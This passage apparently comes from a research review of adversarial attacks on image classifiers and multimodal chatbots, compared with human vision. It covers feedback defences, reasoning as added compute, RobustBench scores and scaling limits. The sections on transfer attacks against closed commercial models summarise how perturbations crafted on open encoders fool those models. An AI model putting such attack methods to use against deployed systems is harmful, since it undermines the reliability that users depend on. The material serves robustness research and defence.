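The researchers trained the network on clean pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They then attacked it with a single gradient step and with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, over a range of L-infinity budgets. Their charts show that the network was more accurate with feedback than without it, especially at larger budgets. Accuracy also rose over the network's successive steps, as we would expect if feedback corrects errors from the first pass.

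But these attacks targeted the first pass. The researchers also tried attacking the final answer through all the steps, which did less damage. They attributed this to the network's depth and to operations with no exact gradient, for which the attack had to use approximations. They sensibly reported the more damaging attack, but this means the results show only that feedback can undo a perturbation designed without taking feedback into account. An attacker who could effectively search for perturbations that make the final answer wrong would do at least as much damage, and perhaps much more.

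This is close to the second explanation that Elsayed and colleagues left open for people, in which feedback only changes which perturbations work.

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, tested sideways signals instead. Neighbouring cells in the retina pass current to each other through gap junctions, which smooths out differences between them. The researchers simulated this for 300 milliseconds per picture and passed the result to an ordinary network. They later rewrote the filter as a recurrent network that unrolls into 600 layers. Without an attack, accuracy was about 89 per cent. Under attack, the filtered networks scored as follows:

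| Network behind the filter | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent | One-step attack, after training with noise | Projected gradient descent, after training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 57% | 48% | 76% | 83% |
| VGG19 | 71% | 68% | 70% | 69% |
| Inception V3 | 56% | 44% | 79% | 85% |

The filter looks impressive beside simpler ways of cleaning up the picture, such as JPEG compression, which left accuracy at about 20 per cent under the one-step attack and 10 per cent under projected gradient descent, a many-step attack. But after training with noise, two of the three networks did better against the many-step attack than against the one-step attack. If both attacks had the same budget, the many-step attack must have missed perturbations that a single step could find.

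Yue and colleagues also report that the filter's advantage disappears when gradients can pass through its recurrent version during training. They connect this to the human retina, which gets no feedback from the cortex. The result is another reason to suspect that the filter was partly hiding the gradient.

In the most recent test, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*) had networks judge whether an approaching object would hit the viewer. They attacked the networks by changing the texture on the object's surface, so the perturbation moved and grew with the object.

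One of the networks, RAFT, estimates how things move between video frames and can refine its estimate any number of times. The researchers ran it with 1, 6 and 12 refinements and attacked each version with 100 steps of projected gradient descent. The budgets went up to 15 in the L-infinity norm and 2,000 in the L2 norm. These apply to the values behind the texture before a function squeezes them into the valid range, so they aren't comparable with pixel budgets. The scores are accuracies averaged over the range of budgets:

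| Network and budget type | 1 refinement | 6 refinements | 12 refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, L2 | 63% | 66% | 77% |
| RAFT, L-infinity | 67% | 70% | 79% |
| RAFT with coarse, fly-like input, L2 | 53% | 52% | 52% |
| RAFT with coarse, fly-like input, L-infinity | 63% | 65% | 63% |

Garcia-Duran and colleagues conclude that recurrence makes RAFT more robust to white-box attacks. However, extra refinements did not help when the network received fly-like input, when the attacker did not use gradients, or when the attacker used textures computed on other networks.

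The borrowed textures cast doubt on the main result. Under the L-infinity budgets, they reduced the 12-refinement network's average accuracy to 74 per cent, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 79. An attacker with full access could have used the borrowed textures, so the white-box attack was weaker than it could have been. For the 6-refinement network, the white-box attack was more damaging than the borrowed textures, reducing accuracy to 70 per cent. The advantage of 12 refinements over 6 may therefore be closer to 4 points than 9, and a better attack could remove it.

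The network the study is named after, which is wired according to a map of the fly's visual system, is also recurrent but did badly. It averaged 38 per cent under the L2 attack and 57 per cent under the L-infinity attack. A network with the same dynamics but without the fly's detailed wiring scored 54 and 66 per cent. The fly network updates only once per video frame, so it doesn't test whether refining an answer to the same frame improves robustness. Its results do show that brain-like wiring and recurrence aren't enough to make a network robust.

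A more convincing experiment would combine the control from Calhas and Oliveira with better attacks. Researchers could run the same network with its feedback active and with it silenced, for the same number of steps, and attack each version's final answer through all the steps. They could then add borrowed and gradient-free perturbations, and count a picture as safe only if every attack on it failed. If the version with feedback still had more safe pictures, hidden gradients would be a much less likely explanation.

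### Does more computing time work like a longer look?

Some recent AI models can do more computation on a question by writing out their reasoning before they answer. This is loosely like giving a person longer to look, since the same picture gets more processing.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, using a version of the o1 model that accepts pictures. More reasoning made the model more accurate on adversarial images, but also on the clean versions. The adversarial images had an L-infinity budget of 16 and came from attacks on Google's Bard chatbot, so they had not been adapted to o1. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the success rate of even these attacks fell only from 46 to 39 per cent at the highest level of reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025)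 found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that the benefit for text models also depends heavily on the type of attack.

McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can still make some sense of the attacked picture. They gave the same images to five other models, two of them adversarially trained. In the table, each pair of figures shows accuracy without written reasoning and then with it. The last column shows accuracy on clean pictures minus accuracy on attacked ones.

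| Model | Adversarial training | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures | Points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 69.5%, 82.0% | 38.0%, 44.5% | 31.5, 37.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | None | 63.5%, 68.5% | 27.0%, 27.5% | 36.5, 41.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | None | 57.0%, 67.5% | 13.0%, 18.0% | 44.0, 49.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 61.5%, 71.0% | 56.0%, 65.5% | 5.5, 5.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Heavy | 62.0%, 72.5% | 62.0%, 73.0% | 0.0, −0.5 |

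On the attacked pictures, reasoning gave a clearly significant improvement only in the two adversarially trained models. McDonald and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, but the last column shows that reasoning did not reduce the accuracy lost to the attack. The three ordinary models lost more points to the attack when they reasoned, because their accuracy rose more on clean pictures than on attacked ones. The heavily trained model had lost nothing to the attack without reasoning, so its 11-point gain can't be a recovery from it. Adversarial training provided the robustness, and reasoning helped about as much as it does on any picture.

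The researchers also ran white-box attacks on the three LLaVA models at a budget of 64. To add computation, they lengthened the prompt with up to five copies of a sentence that correctly described the object, and told the model to trust the text over the picture. The average number of attack steps needed to fool the heavily trained model rose from 25 to 63, while for ordinary LLaVA it rose from 6 to 7. The added text makes the attack harder, but it is closer to telling a viewer the answer than to letting them look for longer. In one case, the attack got the heavily trained model to call a football a cube, and the ball in the picture had started to look like one.

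Reasoning also acts at a different stage from feedback in the brain. In models like LLaVA, an image encoder turns the picture into a set of numbers once, and the language model reasons from those numbers. It can use them repeatedly, but it can't make the encoder process the picture again based on a first guess. With another model, InternVL 3.5, thousands of extra words of reasoning significantly improved robustness only after the researchers had adversarially trained the encoder. On one attacked picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning, while the original model wrote that there was no snout and answered incorrectly.

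## Have people and machines been attacked equally hard, and how robust is machine vision now?

Attackers can use a network's weights to design perturbations against it, but to attack people they have to use perturbations made with a model. People may therefore look robust only because nobody has found the right attack.

### Attacking people through a model

Let $h(x+\delta)$ be the probability that a viewer's answer no longer matches the original label of picture $x$ after a change $\delta$. The viewer's true sensitivity at a budget of $\epsilon$ is the worst that any permitted change could do. An experiment measures only the effect of $\delta_m$, the change that works best on some model $m$, so

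$$h(x+\delta_m)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\,h(x+\delta).$$

Gaziv and colleagues therefore describe their results as lower bounds. In their experiment, switching from a standard to a robustified network raised the bound from very little to about 90 per cent. If they had used only the standard network, their results would have looked like strong evidence that people are robust.

Some attacks on networks need only the network's answers, but they would be impractical against a person. A network gives the same probabilities every time it receives the same picture, whereas a person gives one noisy answer and may remember the picture. Suppose someone is choosing between "cat" and "dog", and a small change to the picture raises the share of "cat" answers from 50 to 52 per cent. An experimenter would need about 4,900 answers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that shift, and an attack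 might have to compare hundreds of such changes.

Each person may also have weak points that others don't share. Reznik and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who suggested this in 2015, and add that such weaknesses may stay hidden because it is so hard to target one observer. In their data, targeting made a large difference for networks. The four robustified networks that matched people's choices only about half the time on images aimed at those networks matched them 65 to 72 per cent of the time on images made to divide two other networks.

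Part of that difference is built into the design, but testing a network only on images made to fool other networks would make it seem closer to human vision than it is. Nearly all tests on people have the same weakness. The closest thing to an attack on an individual is probably the set of digits that Wei and colleagues tailored to pairs of viewers.

### How the comparison changes the gap

The gap between people and networks looks largest when researchers compare people with the network they attacked. Gaziv and colleagues also tested a second copy of each network, which is closer to a human viewer's position because the perturbations weren't designed against it. Perturbations from a standard network still badly disrupted its copy, but with robustified networks the gap between people and the copy shrank to a factor of about two. Even this comparison probably makes people look too robust, since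 two ResNet50s have far more in common than a ResNet50 and a brain.

The budgets also differ widely between experiments. The usual robustness test on ImageNet lets each pixel value change by 4 out of 255, which for a picture 224 pixels square is an L2 change of at most 6. The usual test on CIFAR-10 allows 8 out of 255, but its pictures are only 32 pixels square, so the L2 change is at most 1.7. Gaziv and colleagues' main results on people used an L2 budget of 30, five times the ImageNet maximum, so a network's score on the ImageNet test can't be compared with their 90 per cent.

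An L2 budget also lets an attacker concentrate the change on one part of the picture, while an L-infinity budget does not. But when Gaziv and colleagues tried both limits on their targeted perturbations, they judged the effects comparable, though the L2 images were slightly cleaner.

Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest perturbation budget, 2 out of 255, gives a better comparison at the scale of the standard tests. At that budget, people made the predicted choice 52 per cent of the time and the network made it 85 per cent of the time. Both were shown perturbations made using other networks, so the gap can't be due entirely to attackers having more access to a network's workings than to a person's.

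### Scores on the standard tests

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended image classifiers. It tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. On its CIFAR-10 list, a standard network's accuracy falls from 94.8 per cent on clean pictures to 0.0 under attack. An adversarially trained network from 2018 scores 44 per cent under attack, and the best entry, from 2024, scores 74.

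Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench lists with ordinary classifiers. In July 2026 the newest model was still from 2024, so the leading scores show how far this line of work had come by then:

| Test pictures | Budget | Best listed model, clean | Best listed model, attacked | Average of listed models, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity of 8 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 53.4% |
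| CIFAR-10 | L2 of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) | L-infinity of 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity of 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 46.7% |

Some of these scores are probably a little high, because a fixed set of attacks can miss perturbations that an attack designed for a specific defence would find. On the CIFAR-10 list, an add-on called MeanSparse appeared to raise one network's score to 75.3 per cent, but an attack adapted to the add-on reduced it to 73.1. Another MeanSparse network fell from 72.1 to 68.9, and a different kind of defence fell from 71.3 to 64.2.

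The top ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse, and its score of 62.1 per cent comes from AutoAttack alone. One of the networks that Reznik and colleagues tested, a large transformer without MeanSparse, scored 62.3 per cent on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. So the best listed networks get roughly six in ten ImageNet pictures right when an attacker who knows their weights can change each value by 4 out of 255.

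Adversarially trained models also do worse on clean pictures. Bunzel found that the ImageNet ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. The most robust one was 12 points behind the best ordinary classifier. A company that rarely faces attackers might reasonably decide that the added robustness isn't worth the lost accuracy.

The lists omit some work, including *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which extended adversarial training to far larger image datasets. Later work on models that take both images and text has built on the resulting networks.

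### Is there a ceiling at 90 per cent?

The best CIFAR-10 score belongs to a network that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually close the rest of the gap. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated pictures. For training pictures of ideal quality, one of their formulas for the loss on attacked test pictures is

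$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and its training set grow, but $E$ remains however large they become. By their estimate, $E$ corresponds to an accuracy of about 90 per cent. Getting close to that would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

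The exact plateau is uncertain because the best network reached only 74 per cent, and anything above that is extrapolated. Whether the limit is 85 or 95 per cent, making networks bigger won't solve the problem at any realistic cost.

The researchers then tested whether people could do better. AutoAttack had caused their best network to misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team classified those attacked pictures correctly about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-4. If we assume that people would classify the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.5 per cent, very close to the predicted limit for networks.

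That match is easy to misread. The attack targeted the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that the figure doesn't show how people would do if someone attacked them. The team members also misnamed some of the clean versions, enough to account for a third or more of their errors, so the figure isn't purely an effect of the attack. And the pictures came from attacks on one network. Perturbations from robustified networks tend to mean more to people, so attacks on a better network might change what more of the pictures show, in which case the "ceiling" would fall as networks improved.

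The researchers judged that 727 of the 2,629 attacked pictures no longer fit their labels. They classed a picture as invalid if at most one of the four viewers (counting GPT-4) named it correctly and no person did so with high confidence. In 39 per cent of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. For instance, one picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them.

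Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent and the estimate for people from 90.5 to 96.5 per cent, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Bad labels therefore make the test look harder than it is, but they don't explain why the network scores lower than people.

### Models that take both images and text

Many people now use machine vision through chatbots that accept pictures. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked one such model, LLaVA-1.5, with full access to its weights. With changes of up to 8 out of 255 in each pixel value, its performance fell to nearly zero.

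Replacing the model's image encoder with one trained adversarially on pictures and captions at large scale recovered part of the lost performance. Under attack, accuracy on questions about pictures was on average 11.7 points higher than with earlier robust encoders. Adversarial training of the whole model helped further, but only when the model started with a robust encoder. With an ordinary encoder, this training made the model worse on both clean and attacked pictures.

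Malik and colleagues also found that strongly and randomly altering the picture before the model processed it brought an undefended model back to about the level of the robust ones. However, their attacker didn't know about the alterations, and one who did could include them in the attack, as Veerabadran and colleagues did with rotation and resizing.

The weights of the leading commercial models are secret, so attackers have to develop their attacks on open models and transfer them. They typically alter a photograph until open image encoders represent it much like a chosen target picture. In tests in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), published in October, this worked 66.7 per cent of the time on average across three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In an example from *Where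 Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), slightly older models from the same companies all described an altered photograph of a pizza in terms of elephants.

An attack can count as a success in such tests even if it only partly works. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses a scoring method in which the model describes both the altered photograph and the target picture, another model rates how similar the descriptions are, and any score above 0.5 counts as a success. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, an image of a water bird was perturbed towards scissors, and descriptions of the image shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features.

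Newer models sometimes resist a given attack better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that one method of altering a picture and its caption together fooled two small GPT-4.1 models about 69 per cent of the time, but two small GPT-5 models only 33 and 47 per cent of the time. A better attack can erase such a gain. The better of two strong earlier attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna 25.0 per cent of the time, while the October attack succeeded against the same model 55.7 per cent of the time.

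These tests are among the fairer comparisons with people, because the attacker can't compute the machine's gradient either. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment* used a budget of 16 out of 255, and Veerabadran and colleagues found that people named single pictures with few errors at that budget. So hiding a model's gradient isn't enough to make it nearly as robust as people are. The attackers still have an advantage over anyone attacking people, because the open encoders they use probably resemble the ones inside commercial models more than they resemble a brain.

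### Can people see the changes?

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked people to spot perturbed pictures. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations and sometimes noticed larger ones, at budgets of up to 8 out of 255. Elsayed and Mozer describe their example at a budget of 16, which some attacks on commercial models use, as more obviously manipulated. Many current attacks are therefore inconspicuous at best.

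Other attacks set no limit on pixel changes but are designed to keep the image looking natural, for instance by recolouring a wall. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six of these attacks on 346 people and collected more than 34,000 ratings of whether pictures looked modified. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. None of the six met the study's threshold for being imperceptible, which was an average rating within 0.2 points of that for real photographs.

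People can notice that an image has been changed without being misled by it. For example, someone can see that a photograph of a pizza looks blotchy and still have no doubt that it shows a pizza. Being able to see the change also protects a system only if a person checks the images, and many systems process images that nobody looks at.

### What people conclude from all this

Networks make mistakes that seem absurd to us, but the evidence suggests that their vision partly resembles ours. Perturbations designed to fool networks shift people's choices slightly, and those generated from robustified networks shift them a lot. Some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures led people and a network to the same wrong answer. On images generated by Reznik and colleagues, 17 robustified networks agreed with one another no more often than they agreed with people.

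Engineers often cite the brain as proof that robust vision is possible. The brain does resist perturbations that defeat today's networks, including most of the valid pictures that fooled the best CIFAR-10 network. But networks have to withstand an attacker who knows their weights, and nobody has tested a brain that way. In recordings from monkeys, individual neurons were quite sensitive, which is a reason not to assume that a brain would withstand such an attack.

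Even if the brain could withstand the same attacks, copying it might not work, because we don't know which of its properties to copy. Adding feedback to networks hasn't clearly made them more robust to strong attacks. Training them to match brain responses has made them somewhat harder to fool, but it hasn't produced the best defences so far. The ten best entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list all rely on adversarial training, often with tens or hundreds of millions of generated images. The brain may still be a good source of ideas.

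The most worrying claim is that someone could alter images to sway people. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues suggested that networks trained on people's ratings of faces might make it possible to perturb a photograph so that a face looks more or less trustworthy, and that such pictures might appear in news reports or political advertising. Gaziv and colleagues also warn that malicious actors could use this kind of work to disrupt people's perception without their consent.

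The experiments measured something much narrower. People named the object in a picture or said which of two pictures looked more like a cat. At the smallest budget, where the change is hard to see, the effect was slight, even though people saw both versions side by side and were asked a question that pointed to the difference. Someone reading the news sees one version and has no such question in mind. The large effects came from perturbations that viewers can often see, and they changed which animal people reported, not their opinion of anyone.

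A proper test would show one group a face perturbed to look trustworthy and another group the same face perturbed the opposite way, then compare their ratings. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,600 people in each group. A third group would see the photograph changed by the same overall amount through ordinary retouching, such as softer light or a slight smile. If retouching shifted ratings as much, adversarial perturbations would add little to what a picture editor can already do.
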